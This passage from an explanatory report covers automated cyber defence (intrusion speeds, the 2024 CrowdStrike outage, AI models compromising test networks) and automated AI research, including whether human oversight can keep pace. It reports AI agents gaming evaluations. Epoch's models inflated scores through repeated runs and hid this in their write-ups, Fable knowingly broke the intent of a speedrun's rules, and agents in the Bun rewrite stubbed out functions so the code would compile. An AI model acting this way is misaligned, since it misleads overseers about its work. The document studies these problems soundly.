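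Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms had to be automatic, which is hard to dispute for the ten minutes of the outbreak. But Microsoft had released a patch, a small change that closes the flaw, about six months earlier, so the owners of those 75,000 machines had had time to install it at their own pace.

### How fast intruders move now

Most break-ins are the work of an intruder rather than a worm. The intruder gets into one computer, moves to others, takes over administrators' accounts, and then steals data or encrypts it for ransom. Two security firms publish widely quoted figures on how quickly this happens. The figures come from intrusions the firms saw themselves, and both firms sell defences, so they benefit when customers believe that people are too slow to respond.

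CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and their move to a second machine. Among criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data started leaving the network within four minutes (CrowdStrike, 2026).

Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and pass the access to a second group, which does the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's Mandiant, reports that the median time between first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The main reason is that the first group, which used to advertise its access for sale, now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. The 22 seconds is a median and measures something different from the 27-second record, although the two often appear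 together as if both were records.

The 22 seconds therefore end when the second group's software arrives, which may be well before anyone uses it. In one case in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the first group's malware was on a computer for about 70 minutes before the hand-off, and the second group began exploring the network 45 minutes after it. Defenders had nearly two hours to stop the attack by cleaning a single computer. Hand-offs of any speed also occurred in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

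In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) combine the two figures to argue that relying on a person to read an alert and withdraw access cannot work. They are right about an intruder who reaches a second machine in 27 seconds. But the average breakout takes about 29 minutes, and in both cases the damage is not yet complete when the intruder reaches the second machine. Mandiant found that ransomware groups often gain administrator privileges within hours, which leaves time for people to act. One security team, still alert after an earlier intrusion, removed a second group within two hours of its arrival.

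The same investigations also measured how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them, which matters more for oversight. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. In the exposure formula, nearly all of that is time to notice. Mandiant partly blames the volume of alerts, which leads analysts to become desensitised or close alerts in bulk without proper analysis. The first sign of a ransomware attack may be a routine-looking warning that nobody reads, like Knight Capital's 97 e-mails.

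AI had little to do with these figures, since Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. That has begun to change. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. None of these attacks used a new kind of weakness, so established precautions still work, but organisations have less time to take them. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch comes out. The owners of the computers Slammer infected had six months to install a patch, but they would have had no time to do so if the attack had come before the patch.

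### What an automated defence does

Security software on each computer reports which programs start, which files they change and where they connect. A central system compares these events with known attacks and with the machine's usual behaviour. It scores anything suspicious by how likely and how serious an attack is. If the score passes a limit, the software can act without waiting for anyone. It can isolate the machine by cutting every connection except the one to the security team, or revoke a user's access by ending their sessions and disabling their account. It can also patch the flaw the attacker is using.

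False alarms make each of these steps risky. Suppose a firm's computers produce a million events a day, and the software mistakes only one harmless event in 100,000 for an attack. It will isolate ten innocent machines every day. If a real attack comes once a month, that makes about 300 mistakes for each real attack, and an alert has about a 0.33 per cent chance of being real. Whether isolating the machine is still worthwhile depends on that chance, *p*, the loss it would prevent, *A*, and the cost of isolating an innocent machine, *F*:

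*Isolate if p × A > (1 − p) × F*

If an attack would cost $1 million, isolating a laptop has an expected saving of about $3,300 and an expected cost of about $200 in lost work, so the software should isolate it at once. If the machine runs a hospital's laboratory and cutting it off costs $50,000, the same alert no longer justifies isolating it automatically, and a person should look first.

The formula treats each mistake as separate, however, and one bad rule can match every machine in a company at the same moment. The cost also depends on whether anybody can reverse the action. The NCSC's framework for judging what to automate includes both concerns among its five tests, which are reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ordered roughly by reach and by how hard a mistake is to undo, the common actions look like this:

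| Action | What it affects | How people undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | Nothing directly | Dismiss it |
| Quarantine a file | One program on one machine | Restore the file |
| Isolate a machine | One machine and its users | Reconnect it, though interrupted work may be lost |
| Revoke a user's access | One person, on every system they use | Restore the account after checking who they are |
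| Disconnect the login system | Everyone in the organisation | Reconnect it after an outage |
| Change software everywhere | Every machine that takes the update | Send the old version, if the machines still start |
| Counterattack | Somebody else's network | Nobody can |

The harm done by revoking access depends on whose account it is. Revoking an ordinary employee's access is a nuisance, but revoking the security team's emergency accounts could leave nobody able to put things right. Mandiant found intruders forcing password changes on such accounts to lock defenders out. An attacker who understood an automatic defence could try to trick it into locking them out instead.

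Ransomware can spread so quickly that defenders manually disconnect their own identity provider, the service that checks who each user is. Mandiant calls the result "a self-inflicted business outage". Disconnecting the provider may be the right choice, but software that did so on a false alarm would cause much of the disruption of a real attack.

Counterattack comes last because attackers usually work through other people's computers. Moore and colleagues recorded Slammer packets from 74,856 addresses in at least nine countries, and the machines at those addresses were victims. Software that struck back at the source would have attacked all of them. An attacker could also forge a packet's return address to trick the defender's software into attacking a hospital. Nobody had been prosecuted for Slammer when Moore and colleagues published their full analysis that summer. A defender who damages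 the wrong network cannot undo the damage, and the network's owner may hit back, which could start the kind of runaway exchange that Scharre fears.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The largest failure of automated defence so far was caused by a security company's own update. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers running its Falcon security software a new file for detecting a technique that attackers use to pass messages between programs. Machines that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had gone down, more than 100 times as many as the Slammer worm is known to have infected. The affected machines made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services.

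The computers crashed because the new type of detection rule had 21 fields, while the program on each computer supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value there, and the program tried to read past the end of its list. Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the file because of a separate fault. As with Knight Capital's Power Peg, the defect had been in working software without causing harm until a new release triggered it.

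CrowdStrike had been more careful with updates to the Falcon program itself, which it released in stages. Customers could also choose to stay a version or two behind. But CrowdStrike sent detection files to everyone at once because they were meant to provide protection before an attack. Customers who had chosen to delay their program updates therefore still received the faulty file.

Withdrawing the bad file protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but did little to repair the ones already crashing. A crashed computer usually loaded the file again when it restarted, and crashed before it could fetch the corrected one. Some recovered after repeated restarts, but for most, a person had to start the machine in a special repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed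 too. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing 8.5 million would take more than two million hours of work. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online.

Seventy-eight minutes is a respectable time for a company to discover, trace and reverse a fault. But in that time, an average of about 1,800 machines crashed every second, and the remote connection that had delivered the file could no longer reach the crashed machines.

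CrowdStrike now sends detection files in stages, starting with its own computers, and lets customers decide when to accept them. It also added checks on the number of fields. Microsoft built a way to remotely repair machines that cannot start, began requiring security firms to release updates gradually, and started work on letting security products run outside the kernel. Nobody approves each file on each machine, but staff can see the first failures before most customers have the file. This restores some of the oversight that instant delivery had removed.

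Customers in the later stages now wait longer for protection. A few hours' wait would have done little harm in July 2024, but a detection file that arrived ten minutes late would have been almost useless against a worm like Slammer.

### Programs that find and fix flaws

Automated defence would be safer if it could close flaws before an attack, when there is time to test the repair. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two contests to encourage this. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies without human help. The programs ran on a simplified operating system built for the contest. Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. It then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

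The scoring penalized downtime, a familiar problem for real defenders. Replacing a program took it out of service for a round, so a system could lose more points by patching a flaw than by leaving it alone. The systems therefore had to determine both whether a repair worked and whether it was worth the interruption.

The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 and used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The finalists' systems, which combined large language models with older analysis tools, together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won $4 million. On average, a task cost about $152 and a patch took about 45 minutes. That is much faster than the weeks organisations often need to patch, but longer than the average breakout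 time, so the method helps most before an intruder arrives. A company under attack also can't test each patch without disturbing its business, as the organisers could.

Automated attack has advanced at least as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a much harder network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The testers had not deliberately left a way in. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test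 in five hours*, 2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in computing. The test ran with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no security team watching the network, and a setup error that gave the models a head start. Five hours would give an alert security team a reasonable chance to step in, so the low price is more worrying than the speed. At $50 each, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000. Attacks on real networks with active defenders would presumably cost more, but a defender with a few analysts could still face far more intrusions than those analysts can examine.

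### Does faster attack rule out human approval?

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that in some cyber operations, human review has become "the step that ensures we lose". An attacker may let software both find and exploit a flaw without human review, while a defender who sends every proposed patch to a reviewer can move only as fast as the reviewer. The piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack. That time fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker forecasts that it will reach one minute by 2028. Google Cloud (2026), whose parent company owns Mandiant, similarly argues that the 22-second hand-off makes sorting alerts at human speed obsolete.

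Like Hill and Gerras, the Cipher Brief article doubts that reviewers add much, especially when they could not have done the work themselves. In one example that did not involve AI, Microsoft paid "digital escorts" in the United States to carry out changes that engineers in China had prepared for government cloud systems, in order to comply with Pentagon restrictions on foreign staff. The escorts often did not understand the changes.

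Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, takes the opposite view in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026). Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's software has no comparable sign of success and acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business function. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some company directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

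The NCSC is nevertheless planning automated defences. Its Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly reports that the agency expects the agents to defend systems "without necessarily needing human intervention". Chismon's warning is about what organisations can rely on today, and he regards making such actions safe as an unsolved research problem. Under the NCSC's current guidance, as DIGIT describes it, the choice between a human in, on or out of the loop depends on what an agent's mistake could do. Joint guidance with other countries, summarised in New Business, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks.

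The two sides are closer than they sound. The Cipher Brief article calls for separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, and for contained and wide effects. Chismon accepts automation where the risk is low. They differ over actions in the middle of the table, especially patches. The article gives patching an isolated system as an example of a suitable automatic step, while Chismon's example of a dangerous one is a patch that takes down the VPN that staff use to reach the network from outside.

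The 2024 outage supports Chismon on this point. CrowdStrike's file looked easy to reverse, and the company reversed it in 78 minutes, but the crashed machines had lost the connection the company needed to repair them. Taking down a VPN could likewise cut off an administrator who is working from home and needs to restore it. A step is reversible only if it leaves the means of reversing it intact, which is hard to guarantee when changing every machine at once.

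Speed is a good reason to let software isolate a single ordinary computer. The software can cut the computer off before a 27-second breakout, and a person can review the decision afterwards, with some work lost in the meantime. It is a much weaker reason to automate changes across a whole organisation, because the median intrusion lasts 14 days before anyone detects it, and a ten-minute wait for approval adds about 0.05 per cent to the attacker's time.

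## Automated AI research: how fast it runs without people

Staff at an AI company rarely have to decide anything within seconds, because training a large model takes months. Their difficulty is volume, since AI agents can write more code and run more experiments than people can read about. Better AI can also help to build still better AI, whereas faster trading software does not design its own replacement.

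In automated AI research, AI agents do the coding, experiments and analysis that produce better AI. The computer scientist I. J. Good described its extreme form in 1964, when he predicted that a machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

### From a question to the next model

AI research runs in a cycle. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a new training method would make a model better at mathematics. They write code to test the idea, run experiments on small models, and judge whether any gain is real or due to luck. Changes that pass these tests are used in training the next large model, which then helps with the following round.

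*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research between two jobs. Research engineers write and fix code, keep experiments running and collect data. Research scientists choose what to test, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing time. So far, agents have taken over much more of the engineers' work than of the scientists'.

Coding has changed the most. AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, AI made 91.3 per cent of code changes by September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

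But the laboratory counted only 11.9 per cent of its merge requests (proposed sets of changes to the main code) as autonomous. It defined these as requests with fewer than three rounds of instruction, so even they could include some human guidance. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, made corrections or rewrote parts.

Agents also do parts of the other steps. One company employee at the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report had used AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Companies use language models to grade answers and filter training data on a huge scale. People still make most decisions about which questions get computing power, which results to believe and what goes into the next large training run.

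### Is AI progress speeding up?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its code. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account the next month. In an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace. Still, the index is better evidence than the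 interview, in which Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of product launches.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found a clearer change at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

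METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

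A pseudonymous writer offers another explanation in the comments collected as *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's similar jump in late 2025 may have come from the same training method, adopted later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

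In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The new trend is much less certain than the old one because it covers only a few months.

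A fall in loss also doesn't show what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, along with more computing power. The loss curve would then bend suddenly even if AI had contributed little. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

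A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Broader indices of capability do not show the same bend. METR suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is still a hypothesis, from a note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

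### Can agents do a whole research project?

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

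Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous count. Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the method's much slower training and excluding gains outside the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about one and a half standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary). Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

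Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several poor results. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. The test used only one human method, so it cannot show how agents would do across the whole field.

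*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from papers that were not yet public. The study gave an agent six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and separate computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard on work that departs from their own, but they were also best placed to spot a shallow answer.

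Agents do better when the goal is a single number. In one contest, programmers compete to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible. Claude Fable cut the record by 7.6 per cent, from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not beat the record. Fable also violated the intent of the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to separate the real gain from the false ones.

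### How all these results can be true

Writing most of the code does not make a laboratory much faster if coding was only part of the work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

*Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ how many times faster it goes)*

If coding takes half of a team's time and agents do it ten times faster, the whole team becomes 1.8 times faster. Even if agents did the coding a hundred times faster, the team would be slightly less than twice as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that a large increase in code need not bring an equal increase in research. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

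The formula helps explain why DeepMind reported little speed-up even though AI wrote nine-tenths of its code changes. It is also consistent with METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, where researchers may use agents for more of their work or may have had more coding to hand over in the first place.

The tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues measured whether an agent could complete a project without people. An agent that cannot do that may still save researchers a great deal of time. Scientists can choose the question, have agents run hundreds of tests, and throw away the bad results. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where agents are strongest. OpenAI's falling loss is consistent with all these findings, because better data, more computing power and human ideas would also lower it.

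Together, the results suggest that people using agents now do AI research somewhat faster, at least at some companies, and that agents alone still do it badly. They do not show that AI research already runs without people.

### Why research could outrun oversight

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 agents running the whole research cycle, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 86 million words a day, or about 0.01 per cent of the output.

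Summaries would have to close that gap. At 10,000 to one, a summary of a 100,000-word book would be ten words long. Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million to one by 2030, or one word for every ten such books, if the number of agents grows as fast as the world's computing power, which has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Much of what agents write is scratch work, and heads of research don't read every line their staff write. If each agent wrote only 100 tokens a second, the starting ratio would be 1,000 to one. But a manager who relies on summaries needs them to include anything that would change a decision. In Epoch's test, someone who read only the write-up would not have learned that repeated runs had inflated Sol's score.

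Lermen's second argument is that the research compounds. In his simple model, the rate at which research ability *C* improves is proportional to *C* itself:

*dC/dt = kC, so C = C₀eᵏᵗ*

Here *C₀* is the starting ability, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed. This is exponential growth, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. AI already grows this way. Computing power doubles about every seven months, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, they double a laboratory's effective computing power every 3.7 months. The model therefore does not, by itself, predict a different kind of growth from today's.

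An explosion requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, would take about 27 months. The same increase would take five years if every doubling took six months, and about 13 years if each took 20 per cent longer than the one before. All three cases start at the same pace, but people would have far less time to understand each new model in the first.

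Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says an intelligence explosion depends on whether better AI adds enough research effort to speed up further progress even with computing power held fixed. He sees METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will arrive sooner than he had expected, and as moderate evidence that an explosion would follow.

The third argument is that automation may speed up capability research more than safety research. Agents learn quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The best models solved about 20 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software test, in 2024 and more than 85 per cent by early 2026. Safety researchers have no comparable test for whether a model is honest or would accept correction. If automation tripled the pace of capability research but sped up safety research by only 50 per cent,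 a company would do three years' worth of capability research and 18 months' worth of safety research in a single year.

Safety research is generally harder to score than capability research, but some of it has measurable goals. Anthropic, for example, has already run agents on the problem of how a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Capability research is also harder to score than the argument implies. Both models in Epoch's test had a clear number to improve, but researchers still had to check every result by hand.

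### What would slow it down

Adding more agents cannot shorten a large training run. gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest runs. Suppose a new model takes nine months, six for research and three for training. If agents did the research ten times faster, the cycle would fall to 3.6 months. It could not drop below three months unless engineers also found a way to train faster.

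Most experiments are much smaller, and some finish almost at once. An agent could train the model from the image-recognition contest a thousand times in a row in about half an hour. The long wait applies much more to each new generation of large models than to the daily research that leads up to it.

Some work also cannot be split up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and each round depends on the last. Two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one. A million agents would need a million different useful tasks, and copies of the same model tend to miss the same things.

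Trammell sees three possible outcomes, depending on how quickly people and AI get better at dividing research among many agents. If that skill improves at least as fast as the supply of agents, work that is hard to divide does not prevent an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, the explosion is delayed. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automation raises the rate of progress once, and progress then continues at that rate. Nobody has measured which case applies. Better tools for coordinating teams of agents, which Anthropic has already developed, make the first more likely.

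Computing power also limits the research, because agents and their experiments need the same chips. A company's current chips can run only a limited number of both, and adding chips, buildings and power supplies can take years. But computing power has so far kept doubling every seven months, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

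These limits affect oversight differently. Training time slows research directly, and people have months to examine what went into a run while it is under way. Work that cannot be split up mostly limits how much faster research can get as agents are added. A chip shortage does both, since it restricts today's experiments and how quickly a company can add more. A cap on growth would not make human review possible again. Even if Lermen's 10,000 agents never became faster or more numerous, they would still produce about 10,000 times as much as a thousand people could read.

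### Where the experts disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a day-and-a-half workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Most of those with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important tasks. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. The table lists those pictures and the evidence that would favour each, which is based largely on indicators the workshop proposed.

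| Picture | What happens | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Agents take over more and more of the work, and each bottleneck soon gives way | Agents master experiments, then ideas, then strategy, at shorter and shorter intervals |
| Fizzle | Agents take over the work, but extra effort brings too little improvement to keep the loop going | Automation keeps rising while progress slows |
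| Amdahl's law | Agents do some tasks, and the rest hold back the whole | Coding gets faster, but choosing questions and judging results do not |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be fast, but it keeps creating new work that only people can do | Researchers' tasks keep changing instead of disappearing |

Each side can explain away evidence for the other. When the workshop met, AI models were poor at using a mouse and keyboard. One side could blame limited intelligence, and the other a software problem that better tools would soon fix. Likewise, as more tasks are automated, one side could conclude that the rest will follow, and the other only that the easy ones came first.

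People still interpret the newer evidence differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Huxiu emphasises DeepMind's 88.1 per cent figure and expects progress to start fast and then level off.

Repeated tests of whole research projects would help to show which side is right. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas, and Epoch's test now fills part of that gap. If later models matched a range of human methods they had never seen, it would be much harder to argue that a lack of ideas will hold automation back. If they kept failing while their coding improved, the argument from Amdahl's law would look stronger. Epoch will need a new paper for each test, because models released after its first test had probably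 learned the answer.

Trammell proposes another experiment: give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. This would test the feedback loop more directly than another count of AI-written code.

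Outsiders may not see such evidence in time. METR (2026) notes that trends in model capability show an acceleration only after the improved models exist. Companies also choose most of what they publish. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

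## Who checks the work of AI research agents

An AI company that lets agents write its code still has to check whether the code is correct. Its staff can read what the agents produce, or approve each action before an agent takes it. Both methods date from a time when reviewers only had to keep up with human colleagues. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where many programmers store their code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

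### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, who works for Anthropic, had the company's AI, Claude, translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents several common memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Claude did it in 11 days with one engineer supervising, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

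Nobody could have read all 535,496 lines in eleven days. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, though the real speed depends on the code and the reader. Reading every line would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. Eleven days contain only 264 hours, so a reviewer who never slept would have covered about a fifth of the lines, and one who read for ten hours a day about 8 per cent. The finished change added just over a million lines, and measured against that total both shares are roughly half as large. At its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 195 such reviewers.

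Sumner put most of his effort into the process that produced the code. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Sumner monitored their output and read a lot of the new code beside the old.

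When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions and let them edit the individual lines of code. For example, some agents made the program compile by replacing broken functions with empty placeholders, and added long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

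Tests largely replaced reading as the way to check the new code. Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks on one operating system. They were written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. Claude did not delete or skip any tests. Sumner confirmed by hand that they were actually running, and merged the new code into Bun only when every test passed.

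These tests were a good substitute for reading the code because they existed before the agents started and people already knew how the program should behave. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating the feat would require an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. New research code rarely comes with such tests, so agents may have to write those too. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a shift from people checking the work themselves to relying on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. That evidence is weaker if the agent also wrote the tests, because it can build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

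### What the tests missed

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which Bun's developers have since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction to update a list of files sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs such an instruction in every build of the program, but Rust removes the whole check from the build that goes to users. The released build therefore stopped updating the list, although the developers' debugging builds still did.

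Another fault affected only very large projects. Claude had left a placeholder value for the size of a storage block, which cut the maximum number of long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Because tests cover only the situations and sizes that people choose, a test would have revealed this only if it had used more than 270,000 long filenames.

People have found 19 faults in the new version, which is a small number for a change of a million lines, and it also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Other faults may remain undiscovered. About five weeks after the merge, Anthropic began shipping the new code in Claude Code, its coding agent. By July it appeared to be running on millions of devices, according to Willison (2026), so any fault the tests had missed could affect many people.

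Bun's developers have since added a form of testing that gives people much less to read. A program feeds unusual inputs to parts of Bun around the clock and passes any failure to Claude, which proposes a repair for a person to review. After 100 billion runs, this had produced about 15 proposals, few enough for people to read properly. However, they still depend on the testing program to detect failures.

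Software is easier to check automatically than most other work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that programs can check other programs and that coding errors show up quickly. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to judge it, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with. Programs can check only part of AI research. A test can show that an experiment's code runs as intended, but not that the experiment measured the right thing or that the question was worth the computing time.

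### How people approve an agent's actions

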